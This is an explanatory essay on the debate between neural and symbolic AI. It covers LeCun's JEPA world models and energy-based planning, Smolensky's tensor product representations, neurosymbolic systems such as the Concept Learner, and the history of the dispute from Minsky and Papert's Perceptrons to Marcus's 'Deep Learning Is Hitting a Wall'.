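LeCun and Manyika discuss the ideal gas law as an example of the kind of description the predicting module should work with. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion molecules, and nobody could measure the position and speed of each one, but the law works without those measurements. It predicts that heating a sealed, rigid container of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise the pressure by 10%. For LeCun, much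 of science consists of finding descriptions like this one, which keep what helps prediction and leave out what nobody can predict. He wants a neural network to find them through training.

That is the purpose of JEPA, his joint-embedding predictive architecture. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, give a version simple enough to set out in full. It has two networks, which train together on recorded video and actions, with no labels and no rewards. The encoder turns the picture at time t, written oₜ, into a vector zₜ of 192 numbers. The predictor takes this vector and the action aₜ and estimates the next vector:

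zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. When the next picture arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the prediction loss is the squared distance between the two:

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

If leaves flicker in the background, the encoder can reduce the loss by leaving them out of the vector.

But the encoder can reduce the loss further by leaving out everything. If it outputs 192 zeros for every picture, the predictor can do the same, and the loss falls to zero although the vectors carry no information. Researchers call this collapse. One way to avoid it is to freeze an encoder already trained for another purpose, but then the model is limited to the information that encoder extracts. In his 2022 paper, LeCun favours adding a term to the loss that keeps the vectors informative, for instance by requiring each number to vary from picture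 to picture and discouraging the numbers from duplicating one another.

Maes and colleagues use a single extra term:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × spread penalty

The vectors from a batch of pictures form a cloud of points in 192 dimensions. The spread penalty is lowest when this cloud follows a bell curve of the same width in every direction. To measure the penalty, the training program picks 1,024 random directions, projects the cloud onto each one to get a list of numbers, and tests how far each list departs from a bell curve. The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies this method, because a cloud that has the right projection in every direction must have the right shape overall. A collapsed encoder puts all its points in one place, so every list repeats a single number and fails the test. To keep both terms low, the encoder has to spread the pictures out using only features that the predictor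 can follow. This is harder in very simple worlds, which Maes and colleagues suggest is why their model did worst in a plain two-room maze, the task most like the corridor.

Some unpredictable details matter too much for the encoder to leave out. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road. The encoder can drop the trees beside the road, but whether the car goes left or right affects everything afterwards. He therefore gives the predictor an extra input, a latent variable, which might be 0 for left and 1 for right. Varying it produces a set of possible futures instead of a blurred average of them. The variable must hold very little information. If it were as large as the vector being predicted, the predictor could ignore the present and copy the answer from the variable.

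LeCun uses "energy" to mean the mismatch between a prediction and its target, so a lower energy means a better fit. He prefers energy to probability because it can score one possible future at a time, without needing a probability distribution over all possible frames.

### Planning by minimising energy

The same measure scores imagined plans when an agent uses a latent model to choose its actions:

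energy = ‖predicted final vector − goal vector‖²

The agent looks for the actions that make this number smallest.

In a simple case, the vector is a single number, the position of a robot. The robot is at 0, the goal is at 10, and the predictor has learned that each action adds its own size to the position. The robot starts with a plan of two moves of 2, which would take it to 4, giving an energy of (4 − 10)² = 36. The slope of the energy with respect to each move is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, so longer moves will lower the energy. With a step size of 0.1, each move grows to 3.2 and the energy falls to about 13. A second round gives moves of 3.92 and an energy of about 4.7, and within a dozen rounds the plan takes the robot almost exactly to the goal. The model's weights stay fixed while the plan changes.

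Maes and colleagues search by sampling instead. Their planner tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the ones with the lowest energy, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The agent carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before it takes a new picture and plans again, so errors in prediction don't build up over the whole task. Working with short vectors also saves time. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one JEPA model took about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a model that generates pixels took about four minutes.

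This method works badly in the corridor because no action lies halfway between "pick up" and "unlock", so there is no slope to follow. Sampling also has trouble if the distance between vectors mostly reflects the agent's position. A plan that fetches the key but never unlocks the door then has the same energy as one that walks straight to the door and stops, even though the first plan is closer to working. More generally, *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) points out that accurate predictions alone do not make good plans easy to find. *LeWAM* (2026) addresses this by training a second part of the network to propose actions, so the search starts from a sensible plan.

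In 2022, LeCun wrote that high-level choices are often discrete, so the agent might have to use tree search or another method that needs no gradient. Symbolic planners use the same kind of search, though here it would run over learned vectors. He preferred that training find representations that turn a discrete problem into a smooth one, but he did not explain how. For long tasks, he proposed stacking JEPAs, with higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. He called planning at several levels "a largely unsolved problem", and Maes and colleagues still list short planning horizons as a limitation of their model.

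### Marcus's objection

Anyone can check whether the agent holds the key by looking at the corridor's rule-based model, but not by looking at a JEPA's vector. Marcus argues that a system needs this kind of explicit knowledge to reason formally and avoid making things up, and that LeCun's kind of model "doesn't lend itself to reasoning". He also reprints a LinkedIn post arguing that a JEPA cannot recover once its input drifts from its training data.

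LeCun replies that planning is a form of reasoning. An agent that works out which actions lead to a goal is drawing conclusions from its model by running it, without reading it. A user can query the model in the same way. To check whether a plan would open a door, the user can encode a picture of the open door and measure how far the model's predicted vector is from that encoding. On drift, NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, by Ying Wang with LeCun and others, that responds to mismatches with its surroundings while it plans.

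The best answer on retrieval is that people can attach labels to the vector. After training, a researcher can fit a small network, called a probe, that extracts a chosen quantity from the vector. Maes and colleagues recovered a block's position and angle this way. Researchers can also add labels during training. LeCun suggested in 2022 that designers could train a JEPA to predict additional variables that matter for a task, and *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) aligns the vectors with measured physical states. A robot built this way could report the position of its arm on request.

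This answers part of the objection. A probe retrieves only the quantities that somebody thought of beforehand and could measure for enough examples. It also gives a state without the rule that governs it, so nobody can tell from it, as they can from the corridor rules, that the door never opens without a key. In LeCun's gas example, choosing pressure and temperature out of all the things one might measure took the kind of abstraction he wants networks to perform. But physicists also wrote the relation as an equation. A student can solve it for whichever quantity is missing, and can see from the assumptions behind it that it will fail for a gas dense enough for the molecules to crowd one another.

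## The case for combining the two

Advocates of hybrids want a system that learns from pixels and has rules that people can read. Their proposals differ mainly in where they put the symbols. Some encode them in the network's own vectors, and others keep them in a separate program that works on the network's output.

### Sentences as matrices

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky encoded symbols as vectors, in work he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he argued that connectionists who ignored symbolic structure would never get past simple tasks. He also thought that a network built only to run a symbolic program would be as brittle as the program.

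His problem arises when a network has to represent a sentence. Suppose the vector for Ann is (1, 2) and the vector for Bob is (3, 1). The simplest way to store both is to add them, which gives (4, 3). But "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" have the same sum, so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. Most networks of the time avoided this by reserving a separate group of units for each position in the sentence. But what such a network learns about "Ann" in one position does not carry over to another.

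Smolensky gave the positions vectors too. He called them roles, and the words that occupy them fillers. Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved be (0.8, −0.6). To bind Ann to the role of lover, the network multiplies each number in Ann's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result, a tensor product, is a 2 × 2 matrix. Adding the matrices for the two bindings gives the matrix for the sentence (a slash separates the rows):

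Ann as lover: [0.6, 0.8 / 1.2, 1.6]

Bob as beloved: [2.4, −1.8 / 0.8, −0.6]

"Ann loves Bob": [3, −1 / 2, 1]

The same steps with the names exchanged give a different matrix for "Bob loves Ann": [2.6, 1.8 / 2.2, −0.4].

To find the lover, the network multiplies each row of the matrix by the lover vector and adds up the products. For "Ann loves Bob", the top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is Ann's vector. Using the beloved vector instead gives (3, 1), which is Bob's. This works because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so multiplying by the lover vector cancels Bob's share of the matrix.

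The example leaves out the verb, which needs its own role, but a plane has room for only two vectors at right angles. If the verb's role were (1, 0), a search for the lover would return Ann plus 0.6 times the vector for "loves". Role vectors of three numbers would solve this. Smolensky showed that a network can recover every filler exactly if it has enough units for its roles, and that errors increase gradually once it has too few. The drawback is that nesting makes the representation larger. In "Carl knows that Ann loves Bob", the matrix for "Ann loves Bob" becomes the filler of another role, so even two-number roles require eight numbers. With ten-number roles, each further level of nesting multiplies the size by ten.

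A network can also work on the whole sentence without taking it apart. Multiplying the matrix for "Ann loves Bob" by the fixed matrix [0.96, 0.28 / 0.28, −0.96] produces the matrix for "Bob loves Ann". The same multiplication swaps any pair of names, including names that were not in the network's training data. No cell stands for Ann, and all four numbers change when the names are swapped, so this can hardly be called a symbolic program.

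Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply about the designer's policy applies here too, since it was the designer who let every name fill every role.

Smolensky also answered connectionists who expected networks to learn all this on their own. He argued that the learning methods of the day were too weak to discover how to represent sentences. That is no longer true, since LLMs handle long sentences without anyone supplying the roles. He also argued that even if a network learned to do it, somebody would still have to explain how, which remains true.

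### What Marcus asked for

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus argued that a mind needs operations over variables, structured representations, and records of individuals kept separate from knowledge about kinds.

A variable is a placeholder that can take any value, and an operation over variables treats every value alike. The corridor's rule for moving right, for example, adds one to the agent's cell, whatever that cell is. Neural networks can have trouble learning such operations. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a plain multilayer network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, such as 0010 and 1010. The trained network copies a new even number such as 1110 correctly, but typically turns 1111 into 1110, because each output unit has its own weights and those of the last unit have only learned to produce 0. A designer could prevent the mistake by sharing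 weights across all positions, as in a convolutional network.

*Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) discusses a related complaint that John McCarthy made in reply to Smolensky. McCarthy thought neural networks had a "propositional fixation", meaning that they could represent facts about particular things but could not express a statement about all things.

The demand for structured representations is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's, since both require parts that combine into wholes, which can themselves be parts of larger wholes. The demand for representations of individuals addresses a weakness in what Hinton saw as the strength of distributed representation. If a network learns that spaniels chase cats, it's useful for it to generalize this to terriers. But in Marcus's example, Aunt Esther wins the lottery, and a network that stores people as overlapping patterns can wrongly generalize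 this to everyone who resembles her. A database avoids this by giving Aunt Esther her own record.

By 2020 Marcus had turned the specification into a programme for AI. It called for a hybrid architecture, a large stock of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning mechanisms, and models of the current situation. He compared such a model to a video game's record of each character's location, health and possessions, which the game updates whenever something happens. His older example was SHRDLU, whose world was a table of blocks. He wanted AI to perceive, update its model and decide in the same way, but in a much messier world.

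Marcus contrasted this with GPT-2, an LLM OpenAI released in 2019. When a story had someone leave clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collect them, GPT-2 placed the clothes at "my mom's house". When a prompt described six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, it gave the total as seventeen. A program with an explicit model would store the clothes' location and the number of frogs, and could look up either. Marcus wrote that without detailed internal models, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2".

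That forecast was too strong, because later LLMs answer both questions easily. He also dismissed Sutton's evidence, arguing that games, speech recognition and image labelling are closed problems, whereas common sense is open-ended. But conversation is also very open-ended, and general methods with a great deal of computing have since done very well at it. His demand for a record that someone can inspect is still justified, because a chatbot that answers the frog question correctly doesn't necessarily store a number that a programmer can read or correct.

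### A network that sees and a program that reasons

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that combines learning with explicit reasoning to answer questions about CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One example is "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" The system answers it in three steps.

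1. A network finds the objects in the picture, and another turns each object into a vector.
2. A third network, the parser, translates the question into a small program: Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red Matte, Scene)))).
3. Ordinary code runs the program from the inside out.

Suppose the picture contains a red matte sphere, with a green cube and a yellow cylinder to its right and a blue cube to its left. The inner Filter gives every object a probability of being red and matte, perhaps 0.97 for the sphere and almost zero for the rest. Relate then scores each object on whether it lies to the right of the sphere, giving perhaps 0.95 for the green cube and the cylinder and 0.02 for the blue cube. The outer Filter compares each score with the object's probability of being a cube and keeps the smaller number. The green cube stays at 0.95, and the cylinder drops to about 0.01.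 Query returns the colour of the remaining object, green.

The networks supply the probabilities. The system learns a vector for "cube" and measures how closely the vector for an object's shape points in the same direction. It learns what "cube" and "red" mean from questions paired with their right answers, without anyone labeling the cubes in the training pictures.

This training uses both ways around LeCun's objection that discrete reasoning blocks the gradient. The vision networks learn by gradient descent, because the code passes on probabilities, and the parser learns from whether its program gave the right answer. A wrong program sometimes gets the right answer by luck, as when "left of the sphere" and "left of the cube" pick out the same red object. Over many pictures, the lucky program fails more often than the correct one, so training reinforces it less.

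The training still depended on starting with easy examples. Mao and colleagues began with short questions about scenes of at most three objects. When they started with crowded scenes instead, the vision part did no better than guessing.

The concept learner needed much less training data than two strong neural networks, TbD and MAC. With all of the training images, it scored 99.2%, TbD 99.1% and MAC 98.9%. With a tenth of the images, the concept learner still scored 98.9%, while TbD fell to 54.2% and MAC to 67.3%. Giving TbD and MAC outlines of the objects hardly helped them, so the gap doesn't come from the object detector alone. The concept learner counts with a line of code, and Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to TbD and MAC having to learn how to count and compare as well as what red looks like.

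Brooks would want to count that line of code among the things the system needed, along with the 4,000 extra pictures, with boxes drawn around the objects, used to train the detector. The experiment is good evidence that built-in knowledge can replace data when it fits the task. It fit CLEVR very well because the dataset's makers generated the questions from programs much like the ones the parser produces.

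The concept learner also handled larger problems better. After training on scenes of fewer than six objects and fairly simple questions, it scored 98.8% on a test with scenes and questions of every size, against 91.9% for TbD. Mao and colleagues had pretrained its parser on the full range of questions, so the test measures perception and program execution more than language understanding. On real photographs, its accuracy was only comparable to that of MAC and a simple neural baseline.

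It did keep one benefit on photographs, since a person can still follow its steps. In one case it picked out a dish instead of the cake the question was about but still answered correctly, so a score alone would have hidden the error.

The system so far only describes still pictures and makes no predictions. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) extends the approach to actions, which brings it close to a world model. Its concept "put-left-of" has a precondition (the robot is holding x), a result (x is left of y) and a neural controller that moves the arm. The precondition and result form a readable rule like those of the corridor. Neural networks decide whether "left of" is true in the camera image and how to carry out the movement.

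A later robot experiment suggests how much this division can help. Timothy Duggan and colleagues compared a hybrid with networks that go directly from images and instructions to movements, on a task with three blocks. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never finished. The hybrid also used far less energy. But a block puzzle has fixed rules, which should favour a hybrid, so the result is weak evidence about less predictable settings such as kitchens.

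### Kautz's six types

The term "neurosymbolic" covers work as varied as matrices of word vectors, a question-answering program and a robot arm. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted this work into six types in a 2020 lecture, published in 2022 as *The Third AI Summer*. His labels show whether the neural or the symbolic part is in charge, with square brackets around a part that the other calls.

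1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic: words go in and words come out, and a network does everything in between. An LLM is an example.
2. Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. AlphaGo's search program, for instance, used networks to judge positions in the game of Go.
3. Neuro | Symbolic: a network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons over them. Kautz's example was the concept learner.
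4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: a symbolic system produces the examples on which a network trains. Researchers at Facebook taught a network to integrate formulas in this way, from problems and solutions that mathematical software had generated.
5. Neuro with a subscript "Symbolic": the designer builds rules into the network's structure or its training. Logic Tensor Networks do this by giving logical statements degrees of truth, which training then tries to raise.
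6. Neuro[Symbolic]: a network calls a symbolic reasoner when it needs one, as when an LLM sends a calculation to the Wolfram Alpha service.

The list helps tell designs apart, but it doesn't settle which systems count as neurosymbolic. If the first type counts, every chatbot is neurosymbolic and the claim that hybrids have succeeded becomes trivial. d'Avila Garcez excludes the first type, arguing that having symbols as input and output does not make an LLM neurosymbolic. He does accept an LLM that writes code together with the system that executes it, which is close to Kautz's sixth type. Kautz has since moved in that direction, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* describes his project as giving LLMs formal reasoning tools.

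The types also offer different guarantees. In the third type, a separate program applies the rules exactly, though it may apply them to the wrong objects. In the fifth type, the rules only influence training. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, concede that a network may not obey such rules after training, and may learn something its designers did not intend.

### Who chooses the symbols?

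All of these designs need a vocabulary, and supplying one is difficult. *Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models* (Barua, Das and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of writing human knowledge down in logic the "knowledge engineering bottleneck", a problem the Cyc project faced for decades. Using a neural network for perception removes some of the work, but somebody still has to decide which objects and properties to represent, such as cubes and colours.

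People made nearly all of these decisions for the concept learner. They wrote its thirteen operations, such as Filter and Count, and they knew beforehand which words in the questions named concepts. The system learned how those concepts look and how to assemble the operations. When the team moved from CLEVR to scenes from the game Minecraft, with questions about the closest creature, they had to add two operations by hand. Likewise, a corridor model with no symbol for time would never learn the rule for a door that swings shut after ten seconds, however many doors it was trained on.

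In their 2025 article, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of concepts is too restrictive for many real uses, and they describe several ways a system could build its own vocabulary. One starts from grammar. When the system meets "orange" used as an adjective, it creates a new symbol, ORANGE, for a property of objects, then learns from pictures what that property looks like. This method needs only a small set of grammatical rules instead of a list of concepts, but it can supply only distinctions that people already have words for.

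Other systems build new concepts from old ones. DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, solves a batch of problems by writing small programs, then looks for pieces that recur and saves them as new functions. If solutions to many mazes include walking to a key, picking it up and returning to the door, "fetch the key" can become a single step in later programs. This makes long solutions much easier to find. Every new function is still a combination of the original ones, so the system can't express anything it couldn't before, and the choice of starting functions still matters.

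An LLM can also propose the symbols. It translates a question into a program and names the concepts the program needs, and the system then learns a representation for each new name. Engineers don't have to list the concepts for each task, though people still shape the choice because the LLM takes its concepts from text they wrote. Letting a neural network choose the symbols is also a sizeable concession to the connectionists.

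d'Avila Garcez proposes to get the symbols out of the network itself. A designer trains a network, extracts rules that approximate what it has learned, reasons with the rules, puts the results back into the network and trains it further. His example is the relation "greater than". A network might learn from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. If the designer can extract the rule that whenever X is greater than Y and Y is greater than Z, X is greater than Z, the rule applies to towers of any height and to numbers too. The designer checks the rules by measuring their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the network's behaviour.

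High fidelity shows that the rules describe the network accurately, but the network may still model the world incorrectly. d'Avila Garcez acknowledges that repeating the cycle does not guarantee a correct model. He also calls extraction the main bottleneck of his method and thinks that extracting knowledge from a network as large as an LLM may be impossible. He would instead extract rules from small parts of a network while it is still training.

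Belle and Marcus also consider it an open question whether machines can learn their high-level concepts. Even systems that learn new concepts mostly just add them to the old ones. Mao and colleagues consider revising or withdrawing a learned concept an unsolved problem, and Cyc needed to do this in the example of Fred and his razor.

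## How hybrid proposals were received from 1969 to 2024

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus gives another reason for the slow progress of hybrids, besides the difficulty of finding the right symbols. He blames the leaders of deep learning, above all Hinton, whose hostility to symbols he believes delayed useful ideas by years. Marcus is involved in this dispute himself, and some of its best-known quotations have reached the public mainly through him. But the dispute began before he was born, and symbolic researchers had the advantage at first.

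### The attack on the perceptron

In the late 1950s the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights. It added up its weighted inputs and output "yes" if the sum exceeded a threshold. Marvin Minsky, who had attended high school with Rosenblatt and later co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought the approach was a dead end, and their arguments at conferences drew an audience. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot do.

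The most famous thing a perceptron cannot do is "exclusive or", which means telling whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. To get all four cases right, the machine must satisfy four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0 (answer no), 0 ≤ t.
- For inputs 1 and 0 (answer yes), w₁ > t.
- For inputs 0 and 1 (answer yes), w₂ > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1 (answer no), w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

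The middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't find them. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is 1, another switches on if both are, and the output unit outputs "yes" when only the first is on.

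Minsky and Papert also studied how perceptrons classify pictures. Papert (1988) recalled in *One AI or Many?* that a small perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but it takes a very large network to tell whether a drawing shows one connected object or several.

In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with people from both camps, Olazaran (1991) found that Rosenblatt had already admitted his machine's serious limits in print. The perceptron judged shapes by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so one that had learned a square on the left would not recognise the same square on the right. Nobody then had a good way to train networks with more layers, so it was unclear whether they would do better. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuition that this extension would be "sterile". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block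 replied in a 1970 review that the potential of such networks was still mostly unexplored.

Block was right. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how the error changes with each weight, working back layer by layer from the output. Papert objected that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive or, and he and Minsky warned that results on toy problems might not hold at realistic sizes. They supported the warning with a theorem showing that learning two tasks in one network can be far harder than learning each separately. But the theorem was about perceptrons, and the warning did not hold for the larger networks of the following decades.

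### Money in the 1960s

Minsky and Papert had technical reasons for their book, but they also wanted to stop rivals from getting money. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were asking for funds to build bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere". He said that he and Papert then set out to establish what the machines could do. In 1988 Papert admitted to "some hostility" and to annoyance that money and effort were going into misleading applications. He said that deeper concerns had mattered more, and that over half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do.

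Papert retold the popular version of the story as a fairy tale. Symbolic AI, a jealous sister, wants to keep the fortune of "Lord DARPA" for herself and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks. (DARPA, originally ARPA, is the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.)

The dates don't fit very well with the story that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. By the time the book came out in 1969, two of the three main American groups had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had switched to adaptive filters and antennas, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of funding for networks in 1966 and moved to robotics within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on, mostly with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that his office could offer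 $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969 because he did not promise large practical benefits. Denicoff's former colleague Marshall Yovits doubted that a bigger perceptron would have achieved much with the hardware of the time.

Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. A few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and the young Hinton in Britain, kept working on networks through the 1970s. Grossberg, who taught at MIT until 1975, later complained of Minsky and Papert's "political hostility". Money for symbolic AI was also insecure. British funders cut support for robotics after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report in 1973.

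Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, asked why so many people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks hopeless, when their theorems covered only simple ones. He concluded that this "official" version took hold because symbolic AI had become an established institution, with its own funding and authority. His argument is persuasive about how the legend spread but weaker on why the field shrank, because his sociological method rules out from the start that one side won by being technically better. In the 1960s nobody could train a network with several layers well, and that would have discouraged funders even without Minsky's criticism.

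*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traced how often other researchers cited 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods over time. It also mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers mentioning "artificial intelligence", linking those who were often cited together. The map split into two tight clusters. Cardon and colleagues write that the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracised the connectionists, but the map can't show this, because two groups that merely read different journals would produce the same split. The computer scientist Luis Lamb gave that milder explanation in a 2021 talk to the Ontolog Forum, saying that separate research communities had developed learning and reasoning on different technical foundations.

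### Hybrids in the 1980s and 1990s

Some of the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s also worked on symbols. *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985), by Hinton and David Touretzky, described a network that could apply if-then rules. In 1990 Hinton edited a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on how networks can process symbols, which included Smolensky's paper on tensor products. Minsky also came to favor a mix, arguing in a 1991 essay that AI would need both symbolic and connectionist methods because each was good at what the other did badly.

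Researchers then held meetings on the subject for years with little public notice. The Institute for Language Technology and Artificial Intelligence's *Think, Volume 2 (1993) Number 1* (1993) came with a call for papers for "Combining Symbolic and Connectionist Processing", a workshop held in Amsterdam in August 1994. The NeSy workshops on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning began in 2005.

By the 1990s neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were doing well. Hinton divides the history into decades in his slides for a talk called *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, under the heading "The sixty year battle for the soul of AI". In his account, symbolic AI "wiped out" the simple networks of the 1960s, and the networks of the 1980s brought much hype and a few real applications. For the 1990s he names a different rival, other machine learning methods, which learned from modest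 amounts of data and, like his own, did not rely on logic. Many of the people who ignored hybrids then also ignored neural networks.

### The aether and the petrol engine

In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the connectionists had the money, the jobs and the attention. By then Hinton had rejected symbols altogether. In a March 2015 talk at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols", he compared classical AI's belief in symbols to the belief that light needs the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists thought this invisible substance filled all space, because every other wave they knew travelled through something. Physicists gave up the idea after Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity made it unnecessary.

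Hinton explained the argument behind the insult in an interview with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. He said researchers had assumed that because words go into a person and words come out, something like words must lie in between. By the same reasoning, someone who looks at a room and then draws it would have to think in pixels. Machine translation was a good example for Hinton, since by late 2016 Google was turning sentences into vectors and the vectors into sentences of another language, with better results than its older system, which used stored phrases. But the argument is about what happens inside a mind or a network, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to connect a network to a database.

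The occasion also complicates the idea that Hinton shut hybrids out, since he was speaking at a symposium on integrating symbolic and neural approaches, where Marcus spoke too. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Integrating Symbolic and Neural Approaches* (2016), a set of notes on the meeting, records that Hinton compared two kinds of memory for networks. One was the Neural Turing Machine, which has a separate table of vectors that the network learns to read and write. Lenat and his colleague Michael Witbrock, who represented Cyc, proposed scaling up explicit reasoning as others had scaled up neural networks, and expected a hybrid to be the most fruitful approach. Cyc's announcement of their talk, *Doug Lenat and Michael Whitbrock Speak at Stanford AI Symposium* (2015), includes a joke in the other direction, calling the human brain a "poor platform" for reasoning. In *Perceptrons Revisited*,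 Bottou (2015) reread Minsky and Papert's book for lessons about the "extinction cycles" of earlier waves that could apply to the new wave of deep learning.

Two months later Hinton, LeCun and Bengio published the *Nature* review that Marcus quotes as an attack on symbols. In the sentence before the one he quotes, they predict that major progress will come from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning. They wanted machines to reason but disagreed with Marcus about how to achieve this.

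According to Marcus, Hinton told a G7 conference in Montreal in 2018 that joining symbols to networks was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and that all recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". The audience laughed. The second claim was already wrong, because AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, used a search procedure written by people. The engine analogy was also weak, because hybrid cars were selling well. Toyota alone had sold more than ten million by 2017.

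Marcus adds that Hinton called investing in classical AI "a disaster". If Marcus reports this fairly, Hinton was warning funders against a rival approach that he sincerely believed would fail, as Minsky had done in the 1960s.

### LeCun, Bengio and Marcus

In January 2018 Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed weaknesses of neural networks, such as their need for huge amounts of data and their trouble with cases unlike their training examples. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several, and compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful to a builder who also owns a hammer and a drill. When the economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the paper on Twitter, LeCun answered, "Thoughtful, perhaps. But mostly wrong nevertheless."

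Marcus writes that LeCun could never articulate his concerns, and that LeCun's tweet was a signal to the field to reject Marcus's views. The tweet contains no argument, but LeCun had debated Marcus at New York University three months earlier on how much innate machinery AI needs, and had argued for very little. Other critics of the paper also gave reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, objected that Marcus had barely mentioned successes such as machine translation.

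The most useful exchange took place in Montreal in December 2019, when Marcus debated Bengio in public. Bengio accepted that networks were still poor at slow, deliberate reasoning and wanted to extend deep learning until it could do it. Writing on Facebook around that time, he bet against a simple hybrid in which a network turns its input into discrete symbols and hands them to an old-fashioned reasoning program. He gave four reasons:

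1. The reasoning part has to learn too.
2. It has to represent uncertainty.
3. Brute-force search becomes hopeless on large problems, so people use fast intuition to guide it.
4. The brain is a neural network all the way through.

Bengio's first three objections are requirements that a hybrid could meet. The concept learner, which Mao and colleagues had published that year, passes probabilities to its program instead of hard symbols, and AlphaGo uses networks to guide its search. The fourth objection faces Fodor and Pylyshyn's earlier reply that neurons may simply be the hardware on which symbols run. Bengio's objections rule out the crudest design, in which an already trained network feeds a set of already written rules, but Marcus was not defending that design.

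### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Many people then believed that bigger networks and more data would be enough to reach human-level AI. Marcus argued that scaling up would not fix faulty reasoning and made-up facts, and he suggested hybrid systems as a way forward.

The journalist Karen Hao describes OpenAI's response in a passage of her book *Empire of AI* that Marcus reprints. Staff had already made an emoji of Marcus to use as a punch line in the company's chat. A month after the essay, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and its president, Greg Brockman, posted a picture made with the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall". The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, tweeted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." LeCun joked on Facebook that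 cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Hao also writes that Marcus had been jeering at OpenAI's mistakes on social media. In a 2025 essay, Marcus complained of "closed-minded egotists" in machine learning.

The jokes did not answer Marcus's essay, because a program that draws well may still reason badly. That spring's image generators also had trouble with systematicity. Asked for a horse riding an astronaut, they tended to draw an astronaut riding a horse, the same mistake as confusing "Ann loves Bob" with "Bob loves Ann". However, the essay's title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", has aged badly, since AI systems kept improving quickly. Marcus can reply that he predicted trouble only for scaling on its own, and that later systems also relied on new kinds of training and on symbolic tools.

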